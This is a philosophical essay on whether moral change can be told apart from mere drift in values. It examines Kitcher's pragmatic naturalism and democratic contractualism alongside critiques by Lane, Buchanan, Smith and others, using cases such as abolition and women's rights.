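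A defender of the step-by-step approach might object that tolerating a change isn't the same as thinking it an improvement. But the problem remains even if people welcome every step. Suppose loyalty starts with a weight of 0.8, and each generation thinks the ideal weight is 0.15 below the one it starts with. The first generation's ideal is then 0.65, so they would welcome a change to 0.6, which is closer to that ideal than 0.8 is. For the same reason, the second generation, whose ideal is 0.45, would welcome a change to 0.4, and the third would welcome a change to 0.2. Yet the first generation would rather have kept the weight at 0.8 than see it fall to 0.2, because 0.8 is 0.15 away from their ideal and 0.2 is 0.45 away.

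If each generation only corrected its factual beliefs and kept the same values, the first generation would accept the final result once it knew everything its descendants had learned. But if the steps change the standard people use to judge them, each generation can approve of its own step even though the first would reject the final result. Taylor describes each new view as less false than the one before. Such gains would accumulate if there were one truth to measure them against, but a Humean constructivist can't assume that there is.

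A series of changes can still be progress, though, even if the first generation would have objected to where it led. The Toleration Act of 1689 let most Protestant dissenters in England worship freely. Catholics could sit in Parliament from 1829 and Jews from 1858, and Charles Bradlaugh, an open atheist, took his seat in 1886. Locke, who refused to tolerate atheists, would surely have objected to Bradlaugh's admission, and many supporters of the 1689 Act would have objected to earlier steps. Few people now think that these objections count against toleration. They mean only that approval of each step cannot by itself prove that the whole series was progress.

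### Revolutions without a shared standard

In the cases so far, people on both sides of a change shared something, if only a dislike of pain or a concern for loyalty. Some moral changes may leave people with no common standard. Philosophers call the most radical changes moral revolutions, and *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues) surveys the literature on them. *Deep disagreement across moral revolutions* (Lane 2024) argues that people on opposite sides of a moral revolution judge moral arguments by different standards, so neither side ought, by its own standards, to accept what the other says. Its examples include the abolition of slavery, the acceptance of homosexuality and the recognition of women as men's moral equals.

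Lane borrows his model from Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. He thinks that people on either side of such a change see different things, use different concepts and follow different practices. Drawing on Ian Hacking, he notes that the category of child abuse emerged only in the later twentieth century and made people notice conduct they had largely ignored. He also uses the historian Thomas Haskell's explanation of abolitionism. Many people in Britain knew that slaves suffered and sympathised with them, but could not see how they were responsible for it. Haskell argues that the spread of wage labour and contracts taught people to trace the effects of their actions over long distances. Before this shift, an argument that British people shared responsibility for colonial slavery would have made little sense to them.

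Michele Moody-Adams argues instead that moral progress only deepens concepts that people already have, such as justice and compassion. If she is right, reformers can always appeal to something in the old standpoint. Lane answers that a concept gets its meaning from the concepts around it, so after a revolution "justice" may no longer mean what it did. Moody-Adams seems to be right about slavery, though Lane's account better fits the idea of child abuse. The best-known image of the British campaign against slavery, from 1787, shows a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and Christian slaveholders heard about brotherhood in church.

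Lane leaves open the possibility that some revolutions are progress. He points out that people have material needs as well as arguments, so they can find that life goes better under a new morality even if they cannot justify it in the terms of the old one. He also thinks that changing one's mind without an argument need not be irrational. We were simply taught much of what we know, and he compares coming to see things in a new way with becoming fluent in a language. Finally, he distinguishes two uses for the idea of progress. Reformers planning further improvements need reasons they can state, but people who want to honour and protect past gains do not need reasons their ancestors could have understood.

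These replies explain how a revolution can be reasonable for the people who go through it, but they do not distinguish progress from mere value change. Ben, the gentle man who joined the Klan, could have learned to see Black people with contempt through the same sort of teaching and habit. A government that brought back slavery could put up monuments celebrating its return. Planters also had needs, and their lives went worse after abolition.

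Lane gives constructivists more help when he describes a way of life as a patchwork of conflicting practices. If he is right, people on opposite sides of a revolution will seldom disagree about everything, and they can argue from what they still share. His view also implies that a single revolution may be a different step for different people. Some people who once condemned homosexuality believed that gay men were a danger to children. Others prized love and fidelity in marriage and had never asked why these should not matter between two men. When these people changed their minds, they corrected a mistake by standards they already held, so we can call the change progress without relying on their new values.

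A third person might have no false beliefs about gay people, apply his religious principles consistently and see no crisis in his church, but come to care less about those principles over the years. His change passes only the later-standpoint test, and a change back would pass it too. The same is true of the move from family appointments to examinations. Taylor, MacIntyre and Mill give us no way to rank such a change above its reversal unless we first decide which values should count.

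## Does Kitcher's account of ethics as problem-solving distinguish progress from drift?

Philip Kitcher thinks we can rank such changes without first choosing between the old values and the new ones. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that people invented ethics to solve problems of living together, and that a change is moral progress if it helps to solve those problems better. He calls this view pragmatic naturalism. The religious man who slowly stopped condemning homosexuality is again a useful example. While he condemned gay men, he ignored what they wanted from their lives, and now he takes some account of it. If he changed back, the old failure would return. On Kitcher's view, the change is therefore better than its reversal, whatever the man values at the time.

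### From limited altruism to shared rules

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, begins before there were human beings, with hominid ancestors who probably lived as chimpanzees and bonobos do now, in groups that mixed ages and sexes. Animals can live this way only if they have some psychological altruism, meaning that they adjust their wishes and feelings to those they perceive in others, and not just to get what they already wanted. Chimpanzees show this altruism only towards some companions and on some occasions. When one of them fails to respond to what another plainly wants, Kitcher calls it an altruism failure. These failures lead to conflict, and the group then has to make peace. Kitcher reports in the book that chimpanzees may spend up to six hours a day huddled together when the group is very tense.

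He thinks human beings escaped from this way of life by learning to give themselves orders. At first, people held back from actions that usually caused trouble because they feared what others would do. Groups later found further motives for obeying, such as pride, solidarity, and awe of ancestors or gods who were believed to see what people did unobserved. The earliest rules were probably very simple, requiring people to share and forbidding them to start fights. Kitcher pictures small bands discussing these rules on roughly equal terms, at least fifty thousand years ago.

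The solutions produced new problems. A rule about sharing food implied that everyone should have enough, so people had a reason to produce more, and they divided up the work. Some of the work needed training, and bands began to prize industry and courage. Trade with neighboring bands required rules that protected strangers, at least for a while. By the time of the ancient writers whose reflections survive, people wanted not only food and safety but also to develop their talents and contribute to their society. Ethics had acquired a second function of opening up new possibilities for human lives.

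Kitcher admits that he is guessing at much of this. Where the evidence is thin, he claims only that events *could* have gone this way, which is enough to show that ethics didn't need a divine revelation or a philosopher's discovery. But he holds that people actually did start making rules to remedy altruism failures, and his account of progress depends on this claim about the original function of ethics.

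### Progress before truth

Kitcher questions whether abolition was progress because the abolitionists had discovered a truth. His example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but felt uneasy, discussed his doubts with other Quakers over the following months, and eventually spent most of his life campaigning against slavery. Kitcher contrasts him with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow. We can explain how the rays made the screen glow and how the glow affected Röntgen. Kitcher knows of no similar explanation of how the wrongness of slavery affected Woolman but not the thousands of people who calmly did the same kind of paperwork.

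Kitcher thinks constructivists explain Woolman no better. There is no sign that Woolman applied Kant's test or any other procedure. Even if he had, he would have had good reason to doubt the procedure or his use of it, because nearly everyone around him disagreed with the result. A constructivist can reply that a judgment may be correct even if nobody has worked it out, just as the traveller to Rome has a reason to board a plane before she knows she needs one. But Kitcher sees no use for a notion of moral truth unless someone can explain how people come to know moral truths.

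Kitcher explains moral progress first and then defines moral truth in terms of it. Engineers can tell that transport has improved without knowing what a perfect system would be like, because they judge improvement by how well they have solved problems such as slow or dangerous journeys. Moral progress likewise consists in performing the functions of ethics more fully and efficiently. On his account, a moral statement is true if the corresponding rule was adopted through a progressive change and would survive every further progressive change. Kitcher's best candidates for true moral statements are vague, such as that it is right to tell the truth.

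Some moral statements and their denials may both fail this test. Two traditions could then keep making progress forever without agreeing. One people might keep making its villages more equal and closely knit, while another keeps expanding what a gifted person can do with her life. Each improves on its own past, but if these two functions of ethics can't be reconciled, there is no fact about which people is ahead. Kitcher accepts this. It does little to weaken the claim that abolition was progress, because that claim compares a society only with its own past.

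Kitcher is a constructivist only in a loose sense. He agrees with constructivists that people make ethics rather than discover moral facts independent of all valuing. But he doesn't think endorsement is enough to make a change progress. Everyone in a society could welcome a change that made its altruism failures worse, and they would be wrong to call it progress. This is how he avoids the premise that every moral standard comes from a standpoint.

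Kitcher finds in Mantzavinos (2012), *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, the charge that he has hidden a value judgment in the word "function". Kitcher (2012) replies in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* that the tensions of early social life would get in the way of almost anyone, whatever that person wanted. He says we can find this out by observation, just as we found out that humans normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. He doesn't mind if someone still wants to call the notion normative, since there is no mystery about how we apply it.

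If this is right, Kitcher, unlike Street, can say that of the two Klansmen, Alex has improved and Ben has got worse, though each approves of his own change. This is because Alex, who gave up his racism, has started to respond to the wishes of his Black neighbours, while Ben, who took it up, has stopped doing so.

### A clear case and a conflict

One of Kitcher's examples of progress is a change in an ancient rule of punishment. Under an early form of "an eye for an eye", if a man killed another man's child, his own child had to die. Later, the killer himself had to die. The old rule disregarded the wishes of an innocent child, and the new one removes that failure. The new rule also seems to give the victim's family redress and discourage killing about as well as the old one did. Kitcher doesn't regard the later rule as the last word on punishment, but the change is progress on his account,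 even if some fathers would have preferred the old rule.

Abolition seems an equally clear case of progress, but explaining why takes an extra step. Slavery frustrated nearly everything that enslaved people wanted. But abolition frustrated slaveholders' desire to keep their slaves, and ignoring that desire also seems to be an altruism failure. Kitcher answers that people who negotiate rules have to separate the desires they can endorse from those he calls contaminated. A desire to own other people is a good candidate, since nobody can satisfy it without overriding someone else's wishes. But slaveholders also took part in the conversation about slavery, with far more power than the people they owned, and they denied that ignoring a slave's wishes was a failure. Kitcher writes that progress came when participants finally endorsed Woolman's view that it was. His account needs the failure to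 have existed before anyone agreed about it. Otherwise the agreement itself would make abolition progress, and a later agreement to bring slavery back could count as progress too.

The account is harder to apply when the two functions conflict. A foraging band gives everyone a share but leaves no one free to spend a lifetime studying the stars. An early city frees a few people to do so, while most people work for others and have less say in how they live. Suppose we could score each way of life from 0 to 10 on both functions.

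| Way of life | Responding to everyone's wishes | Opening up possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging band | 8 | 2 |
| Early city | 3 | 9 |

Kitcher thinks people have to deliberate about which package of gains and losses is better, in light of the problems that brought them to this point. He rejects the strict rule that a change is progress only if no function gets worse, which would count neither founding the city nor abandoning it as progress, and the lenient rule that a change is progress if any function improves, which would count both.

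Kitcher proposes renewing the emphasis on the original function while keeping much of what cities made possible, so that everyone has a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life. He insists that this is only a proposal. No moral experts exist who could discover the right weights for the two functions, so people have to decide on them collectively.

The weights matter as much here as they did for loyalty and equality. If responding to everyone's wishes has a weight of 0.8 and opening up possibilities a weight of 0.2, the band beats the city by 6.8 to 4.2. If we reverse the weights, the city wins by 7.8 to 3.2. When functions conflict, Kitcher no longer has a standard that is independent of what people endorse. He relies on democratic contractualism, his ideal conversation among everyone affected, so he can distinguish progress from drift in these cases only if people can do so through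 such a conversation.

### Keeping the peace or responding to people

Even in cases without conflict, we have to know what the original function was. Allen Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher sometimes describes the function of the first rules as avoiding the fights and wasted time that altruism failures cause, and sometimes as remedying the failures themselves, whatever their effects. In a small band the two aims called for the same rules, because the group needed every adult and each could threaten to stop cooperating. In a large and unequal society they can call for different rules, because a ruling elite can frighten people into keeping the peace while ignoring what they want.

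Kitcher holds that such an elite isn't making moral progress, because it treats the symptoms, not the disease. Buchanan asks why that isn't good enough if people only ever wanted to be rid of the symptoms. If they instead wanted to respond to everyone's wishes for its own sake, they already had a moral aim, and Kitcher has not explained how morality grew out of something non-moral.

Kitcher replies that "altruism failure" has no moral content built into it. It means a failure to respond to other people, and does not imply that everyone's wishes deserve equal weight. He compares our limited altruism to a parasitic infection, whose effects are so widespread that the only real treatment is to deal with the cause. As a matter of fact, early bands could not do this without attending to the wishes of all their members. (Buchanan doubts even this, because women have a lower position than men in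 a good many foraging societies today. Kitcher prefers the evidence from the !Kung of southern Africa, who go to great lengths to keep one another equal.)

The reply handles the charge of hidden moral content better than Buchanan's other question of why people should keep treating the cause once some of them have learned to suppress the symptoms by force. The pharaohs kept order in Egypt for centuries at a time without asking most Egyptians what they wanted. Societies that ignore their members' wishes may do worse in the long run. Buchanan suggests that Kitcher could have argued this, but he finds no such argument in the book.

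In *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Michael Smith shows what follows if the function of ethics is to keep people cooperating. Suppose men and women would cooperate stably under rules that gave women some of what they wanted and left men with most of the power. Smith argues that, on Kitcher's account of truth, it would be false that women are the equals of men. It would be true only that they are equals insofar as treating them otherwise would interfere with cooperation. A widespread belief in full equality might even help men keep most of the power, if women stopped pressing for change because they thought men already agreed with them. Smith makes a similar point about animals, since people ignore enormous amounts of animal pain with little effect on how well they cooperate.

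From what he says to Buchanan, Kitcher would presumably deny that the function of ethics is merely to keep people cooperating. If the failure to respond is the disease, men who ignore women's wishes still have the disease when women put up with it. This answers Smith, but it puts Kitcher on the side of Buchanan's dilemma where he must explain why an altruism failure matters when it causes no trouble. The best answer is probably that it always causes trouble for someone. A woman whose family won't let her study has a problem even if she never complains. But her father may have no problem, and to count her frustration against his contentment we need a reason to think she matters as much as he does.

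Smith would prefer Kitcher to give up his account of truth and become a non-cognitivist, someone who holds that moral judgments express attitudes. For a non-cognitivist, someone who says that women are the equals of men is supporting a rule that treats them as equals, and she can support that rule even if it would make cooperation harder. In his reply to Mantzavinos, Kitcher had objected that non-cognitivists need to explain why later emotions are more fitting than earlier ones, and that he could not find such an explanation. Smith answers that the request is ambiguous. If "fitting" emotions are those that sustain cooperation, a non-cognitivist can use Kitcher's own explanation. If they are those that lead people to make true moral claims, the non-cognitivist answers by endorsing emotions much like her own.

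This lets her sincerely call women's equality progress. But a man who wants women back under their fathers' control can endorse his own emotions in the same way and call the opposite change progress just as sincerely. Smith's alternative therefore brings back the later-standpoint test. His criticism of Kitcher is powerful, but his alternative does less to separate progress from drift than Kitcher's account does.

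### Why should the original function still matter?

Kitcher's account of progress depends heavily on the claim that the original function of ethics, in prehistory, was to remedy altruism failures. The reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people may instead have first made rules so as not to disgust one another when they ate together, or to protect themselves from poisons and parasites. If so, Kitcher loses much of the support for his account.

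Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) offer another rival history in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*. They argue that human beings needed rules to develop language, care for children jointly and pass on how to make axes and spears, long before the date Kitcher gives for the beginning of ethics. Kitcher replies that fifty thousand years was a minimum and that he is happy with an earlier date. He also thinks that altruism failures were part of all these problems, because people who don't respond to one another can't hunt or teach together for long. This protects his history, but if nearly every breakdown of cooperation involves an altruism failure, it becomes harder to imagine evidence that the original function was something else.

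But if archaeologists did find such evidence and proved that the first rules were about table manners, hardly anyone would conclude that abolition was not progress. Abolition seems to be progress because slavery ignored what enslaved people wanted, whether or not ignoring people's wishes was the first problem our ancestors made rules about.

Buchanan and Powell, who think there are several irreducible kinds of moral progress, raise a related point in their 2018 book. They ask why coping with altruism failures should be all that matters now, even if ethics began as a way of doing so. People often put old inventions to new uses, and they don't usually think the original use should take priority.

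Kitcher's 2012 replies predate this book, but they contain part of an answer to it. He never held that the original function is the only one. When the philosopher Zed Adams asked whether it would be a great joy to see every altruism failure prevented, Kitcher said that such a world would be splendid, but that ethics would still be unfinished. His reason was that people keep developing new ideas of what a good life is that make their earlier ones look childish.

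Kitcher does, however, give the original function a kind of priority. He defends this by arguing that someone who wants to neglect most people and cultivate a talented few must also explain how ethical life would continue and who belongs to the few, which he thinks would be very hard to do coherently. He asks those who reject ethics altogether what they would put in its place, since the only alternative we know of is the tense and limited life of our hominid ancestors.

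Neither reply seems strong enough. Aristocrats had a clear test for who belonged to the few, namely birth, and societies relied on it for centuries. Kitcher can object that people who sympathised with one another would reject this test if they discussed it, but an aristocrat has no reason to accept their verdict. A clever cheat can also agree that human beings need ethics and hope everyone else will go on practising it. Kitcher gives people as a group a good reason to continue the ethical project, but it is much less clear that he gives such a reason to each person who would gain by neglecting the others.

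### What if the problems change?

Braddock and Rosenberg also doubt that moral progress can last. They distinguish local progress, in which a change serves the functions of ethics better at the time, from global progress, in which a change introduces something that every later local advance would preserve. Kitcher needs global progress for moral truth, but they see no guarantee of it. A rule that solves a problem in one environment may be useless or harmful in another, just as a polar bear's white coat hides it on snow but exposes it when the snow melts.

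They give two examples. If cheap energy ended all scarcity, altruism failures might hardly matter, and the rules against them would no longer serve a purpose. Most people would think those rules were still correct. In extreme scarcity, an equal division of food might kill two people when either could have survived by eating all of it. Over a long enough future, the rules that count as progressive might change in a repeating cycle. Scientists have a better chance of converging on one theory, because the basic laws of nature presumably stay the same.

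Kitcher answers with the example of honesty. As long as people live together and need information from each other, lying will usually mean failing to respond to what someone wants, so each progressive change will keep some rule against it. He grants that this assumes these conditions will last. If they ended and we became self-sufficient angels, there would be no ethical project left, and so no further progressive changes that could remove the rule. He also grants that the example doesn't settle the matter for other moral rules, some of which may turn out not to be true in his sense.

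The objection is a bigger problem for moral truth than for moral progress. Kitcher can treat a reversal as progress when it responds to changed circumstances. A town may be right to ration water during a drought and right to stop when the rain comes, because each decision solves the problem the town has at the time. But if the society that adopts examinations goes back to family appointments only because its values have shifted, Kitcher can treat that reversal as a relapse.

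### Does success need moral facts to explain it?

Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, accepts most of Kitcher's history of ethics but thinks it needs a modest moral realism to complete it. He argues that if some ways of living together succeed where others fail, people must be detecting something that guides them. He calls what they detect moral affordances, which are features of a situation that offer an opportunity to do something morally valuable. For example, a hurt child offers passers-by an opportunity to help.

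Rottschaefer supports this with research showing that parents who explain how a child's behaviour hurts others do better at teaching her moral norms than parents who mainly use force or withdraw their affection. He infers that the harm itself, and not just the parents' authority, helps to shape her moral beliefs. He suggests that Woolman's unease worked in the same way. Woolman already had a capacity for empathy, and it responded to a situation in which people seldom used theirs.

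Kitcher replies that the research concerns children learning a morality their community already has. They would learn it the same way whether or not the community had got morality right. A realist has to show that communities first arrived at their moral ideas by detecting moral facts, and Kitcher finds no historical evidence that they did. Nor does he think empathy can supply it. Woolman knew that other decent people did not share his feeling, and nothing in the feeling marked it as correct, but it gave him a reason to start a conversation.

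Kitcher seems right that children in these studies are detecting harm, and that getting from harm to wrongness takes a further step. But Rottschaefer is also right that Kitcher relies on facts that nobody's approval can alter. These include whether an enslaved woman wanted to stay with her children, and whether the man who sold her took any notice. A realist who thinks that moral truths are truths about human interests might say that she needs no other moral facts. Braddock and Rosenberg add that if empathy tends to lead people towards progress, as Kitcher believes, such a realist can say that it tends to lead them towards the truth. Woolman's story then gives us little reason to prefer Kitcher's view to the realist's.

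### Two relativists who believe in progress

David Wong and David Velleman also explain morality by what it does for people, and they combine this with relativism. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong holds that a morality has to make cooperation possible and help people to lead worthwhile lives. Human nature limits the ways of doing this, so some moralities are inadequate. He also thinks that a morality must be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods, which rules out many defences of slavery and of the subjection of women. Several moralities can meet these conditions. One may put community first and another individual rights, and neither is the single true morality. A society therefore makes progress when it replaces an inadequate morality with an adequate one, and may merely drift when it replaces one adequate morality with another. The town that came to prize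 thrift above hospitality probably drifted. Kitcher also allows for traditions that never converge, but Wong distinguishes progress from drift more clearly.

Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013) starts from people's need to make sense of themselves and one another. Members of a community must understand what the others are doing in order to deal with them, so they settle on shared ways of acting, which shape their reasons. Other communities settle on other ways, and there is no neutral set of reasons for ranking them all. A community can still get better at meeting the need for mutual understanding, and Velleman thinks this need tends to push people in a broadly moral direction.

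This is a thinner standard than Kitcher's. In a strict caste society, everyone, including the people at the bottom, may understand what everyone else is doing and why. Wong can criticise such a society if its rules rest on false beliefs about the lower castes. Kitcher can criticise it even if the rules don't rest on false beliefs, because they ignore what the people at the bottom want. But he still has to persuade those at the top that this is a problem for them.

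## Can a fair procedure make its outcome count as progress?

Kitcher would bring people at the top into a conversation with everyone else. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he develops this conversation, which he calls democratic contractualism, into a general method for settling moral disputes. If the method is fair enough, a change might count as progress simply because the method produced it. Nobody would then need a separate standard for ranking the old and new values.

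### From a complaint to a tested answer

Benedict Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, compares Kitcher's method to a well-run meeting with three constraints: everyone the matter might affect takes part, they all have the best factual information, and they regard one another with sympathy and as equals. Kitcher spells the method out in eleven principles, which Kellogg (2022) lists at the end of his review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*. The principles are less strict about attendance and require only that someone represent each point of view.

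Cambridge University's treatment of women shows how the method would work. By the 1890s women had sat the university's examinations for years but could not take degrees. In 1897 the graduates, all of them men, voted against giving women even the titles of degrees, and women did not receive full degrees until 1948.

Under Kitcher's method, an inquiry can begin as soon as someone resents what accepted morality allows, as many of the women students did. People first decide whether the complaint is urgent, and they must start from sympathy with those who brought it. Then they discuss whether the rule really is a problem. They may rely on some Victorian doctors' claim that hard study damaged women's health only if it fits the best evidence. If they agree that the rule is a problem, they suggest remedies, discuss them and try them out. They reach what Kitcher calls a justified resolution when everyone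 affected would endorse the move from the old arrangement to the new one. The vote of 1897 was not a justified resolution, because the women had no part in it.

A justified resolution might still turn out badly, so Kitcher adds a test, which we can call the retention criterion. A change is progress if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified resolutions. Giving women degrees meets the criterion if no later conversation under the three constraints would take the degrees away. In *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher applied this test only to moral truth. In 2021 he uses it to define progress, which makes the procedure much more important.

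### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

Lane adapts Rawls's distinction between perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice, which Rawls illustrates with cutting a cake, holding a trial and gambling. A perfect procedure for moral progress would always produce changes that are progress by some independent standard, and an imperfect one would usually do so. With pure procedural progress, the procedure is the only standard. Lane reads democratic contractualism as a theory of pure procedural progress. He notes that the analogy with justice isn't exact. A trial ends with a verdict, whereas people can go on reforming their morality indefinitely. Individuals can also make moral progress in their own choices, while justice, as Rawls sees it, concerns the basic institutions of society.

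On Lane's reading, progress differs from drift in how the change came about. The society that stopped giving public posts to relatives and began to hold examinations made progress if the old families, the new candidates and the people the officials govern all agreed to the change under the three constraints, and would go on agreeing to it. If people simply came to care less about loyalty as they grew richer, the change was drift.

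The retention criterion also seems to avoid an absurd result of the later-standpoint test, which would count it as progress when this society adopts examinations and again when it drops them. If an endless series of conversations would keep the examinations, it would not bring back family appointments, so the two changes can't both be progress.

But this holds only if the series can go just one way, and what people discuss next may depend on whose complaint they hear first. Suppose that in one series they keep the examinations for ever. In another they turn to the loneliness of old people, come to value family loyalty more, and restore family appointments for good. Kitcher's wording requires only that *an* endless series would keep the change. On that reading, both the change and its reversal are progress. A stricter reading would require every possible series to keep the change, so neither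 would be progress. This would separate progress from drift much better, though fewer changes would pass. Abolition probably would, because the people in danger of enslavement would take part in every conversation and object each time.

### Does the conversation have to take place?

Few of the changes people celebrate came from anything like an ideal conversation. Kellogg cites American women's struggle for the vote. When Virginia Minor tried to register in St Louis in 1872, the registrar turned her away, and the nine men on the Supreme Court later ruled against her. The Nineteenth Amendment came only in 1920, after decades of campaigning and a war that had brought many women into paid work. A philosopher commenting on Kitcher's lectures in *Moral Progress* objects that much of the history of moral progress has been a history of power.

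Kellogg thinks both pictures are too simple. People's preferences rest on habits, which talk alone seldom changes but a long conflict can. He mentions Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who helped patients to die and was convicted of homicide in 1999. In Kellogg's view, it took Kevorkian's imprisonment to move the debate beyond whether such deaths were suicide or homicide.

If progress required an actual conversation, votes for women might not count as progress, and the end of American slavery, which took a civil war, certainly would not. Kitcher avoids this result by asking what people *would* endorse in an ideal conversation. In *Progressive Valuation*, a draft chapter for a later book, he treats his method as a faster and safer version of a process that real societies went through slowly, often at risk of going wrong.

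The hypothetical test seems the right choice, since abolition should still count as progress even though soldiers helped to bring it about. A drawback is that the test treats how a change came about only as evidence of what an ideal conversation would conclude. Suppose two towns end segregation in their workplaces, one after years of fair discussion and the other because a factory owner doesn't want to pay for two canteens. If an ideal conversation would endorse the change, both towns have made progress. The test is also further from Rawls's gamblers than Lane's reading suggests, because the result of their gambling is fair only if the bets actually take place. Under the hypothetical test, a town drifts if it makes a change that no ideal conversation would endorse or that later conversations would undo, so we have to work out what people would have said.

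We also need to know that Kitcher has described the right conversation. He arrived at his constraints by studying what had advanced the abolition of slavery, the widening of women's opportunities and the acceptance of same-sex love. Lane points out that this assumes all three were rough attempts at a single procedure. He regards that as an empirical claim, which historians could refute by showing that the three changes had little in common.

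### When nobody complains

A method that starts from complaints has trouble when people don't complain. Kitcher calls it "false consciousness" when a community reserves some ideals of life for one group and at least some of the people it excludes accept this, even though some of them could have pursued those ideals successfully. In the extreme case, nobody objects.

Suppose that in a remote valley the youngest daughter of every family stays unmarried and looks after her parents. Some would have made excellent teachers, but they are proud of their role, and nobody thinks it unfair. If a few protested and their fathers refused to listen, the fathers would be breaking the rules of the conversation. Lane thinks Kitcher's method can deal with that. But if nobody protests, the matter never comes up, and even a man who sympathises with the daughters may reasonably conclude that nothing needs to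 change.

Kitcher traces this kind of acceptance to earlier discussions that broke the constraints, in which men claimed authority over moral questions and women learned to defer to them. Lane asks why this history should matter now. One answer is that it may have left false beliefs behind. People in the valley may think that nobody anywhere cares for old parents in a different way, that the arrangement serves everyone when it mainly serves the parents, or that the daughters are unsuited to other work when they only lack training. The requirement of good information rules out all of these beliefs. In Lane's difficult case, people have their facts right, and the only objection to the ideal of the dutiful daughter is that it comes from generations of fathers who did not let their daughters speak.

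To reject the ideal for that reason alone would be to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a view by its origin. Lane borrows a point from the philosopher Raymond Geuss, that people may know they acquired a belief under coercion and still hold that they would have acquired it in freedom. Lane considers two ways in which a bad origin might count against a view:

- The process that produced it may have had no tendency to lead people to moral facts. But a pure proceduralist doesn't believe in moral facts that are independent of the procedure.
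- People in a fair conversation might condemn the process. But they could still approve of the result, just as a couple whose parents pressured them into marrying may resent the pressure and want to stay married.

Buchanan has argued that people who defer too much to authority risk doing serious wrong. Lane thinks a pure proceduralist can't use this argument either, because if people follow the procedure from now on, there is no independent standard of right for them to violate.

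Kitcher's remedy is that a society should periodically check, even when nobody complains, whether it can justify reserving certain ideals for certain groups. People decide which restrictions to check first by estimating how much suffering and confinement each would be causing if it turned out to be unjustified.

Lane doubts that a pure proceduralist has any reason to hold such reviews. If nobody feels that anything is wrong, reviewers can find a problem only by using a standard that doesn't come from the procedure. He also thinks people almost never learn that something is morally amiss unless somebody tells them. He considers starting moral inquiries at intervals as a precaution as silly as assembling a group whenever one person has a moral problem. So Kitcher must either adopt an independent standard, which would make his procedure perfect or imperfect rather than pure, or accept that people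 have no obligation to make progress where nobody complains. Lane recommends the second option. He thinks we diagnose extreme false consciousness in past societies only with hindsight.

Lane gives up on reviews too soon. People in an ideal conversation know some history, including that many women who had accepted narrow roles were glad to leave them once they could. Since silence has concealed discontent before, the participants could sensibly agree to ask again every twenty years, just as people without symptoms agree to medical screening. Their reason would come from earlier complaints and would not need an independent standard.

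Screening makes sense because a tumour is there whether or not anyone looks for it, and Lane could say that a moral review has nothing comparable to find. But if the test is what an ideal conversation would conclude, a review does have something to find, namely what the daughters would say if they knew the alternatives and could speak freely. The first principle Kellogg lists supports this reading. Under it, someone's resentment is enough to make a situation provisionally a problem and start an inquiry, but the principle doesn't require resentment, so there may be a problem even when nobody complains.

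A review can include experiments as well as questions. Testini (2024), in *Progresso morale ed evoluzione*, notes that Kitcher's main tool for these cases is the social experiment, which Mill and Harriet Taylor recommended for testing Victorian beliefs about women. A few of the valley's daughters could train as teachers while neighbours looked after their parents. Some might discover that they wanted to continue, and the review would then have a complaint to consider.

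But the daughters might all come home and say, knowing both lives, that they prefer the old one. Under Kitcher's method, there would then be no problem. Many people would suspect that the daughters' upbringing had decided their preference before they left. To act on this suspicion, Kitcher would have to explain why the wishes they would have had after a different upbringing should count for more than their actual wishes.

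In *Progressive Valuation*, Kitcher goes some way towards this. Other people may complain on behalf of those who suffer, and they may notice that a contented person's talents have gone to waste. So a person can be wrong to be satisfied with her life, and Kitcher would test her satisfaction through an ideal discussion between her and the people her life affects. He also suggests three conditions for living well: some freedom to choose the pattern of one's life, some success in following it, and some contribution to something beyond oneself. The valley's daughters contribute a great deal, but they have very little choice about how they live.

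Lane could reply that Kitcher has now adopted an independent standard. Kitcher, however, presents the three conditions as lessons people have learned by reflecting on many lives over a long history, and he leaves them open to revision. This is a fair answer for a society that has lived through that history, but the people of the valley have not. An outsider would have to show them why the regrets of women elsewhere should matter for daughters who have no such regrets.

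### Why would the outcome matter?

Lane's second challenge applies even when people do complain. Alphabetizing a bookshelf isn't moral progress because it hardly matters, whereas abolition mattered enormously. A theory with an independent moral standard can use that standard to explain the difference, but a pure proceduralist can appeal only to the procedure. Lane imagines someone replying "Progress, Shmogress!", in the manner of Enoch's objection to Korsgaard.

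He suggests that a proceduralist might try to reply by starting with a need that people will always have and adopting a procedure because it serves that need. Each result of the procedure then matters because the need does. For Kitcher, the need comes from the limits of human responsiveness to others. But Kitcher says in a footnote that the invention of morality was *social* progress, which first made moral progress possible. Lane takes social progress to mean that more people lead somewhat successful lives that they have chosen and that help others flourish. Everyone then has an interest in the procedure, since our plans are more likely to succeed in a society that settles disputes this way. Lane compares this to the philosopher Peter Strawson's minimal conception of morality, on which morality matters only as a condition of everything else that matters.

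Lane objects that this shows why progress is useful without showing that it is morally good. People who oppose slavery are not usually trying to protect everybody's plans. Lane thinks it far more plausible that Woolman simply came to see selling human beings as wrong. If people who make moral judgments are trying to become morally better, but the procedure can only make their life together smoother, Kitcher's theory implies that their moral thinking rests on a mistake.

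Kitcher could answer that we have learned to ask a better question, about what serves people's interests instead of what matters in itself. Lane replies that the new question is better only if we already judge questions by how well the answers serve people's interests. Someone who cares about what matters in itself will think we have changed the subject.

Lane is right about that, but his argument about Woolman confuses the reason for having a practice with the reasons people act on within it. Natural selection may have made parents love their children because loving parents left more descendants. It doesn't follow that parents love their children for the sake of their genes, or that their love is a mistake. Similarly, morality may have begun as a way to ease social tension, but the people who take part in Kitcher's conversation respond to an enslaved woman because she is suffering. This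 explains why abolition matters to everyone who enters the conversation in the required spirit. It doesn't give a slaveholder who would rather stay out a reason to enter, or show that he is missing anything of moral importance.

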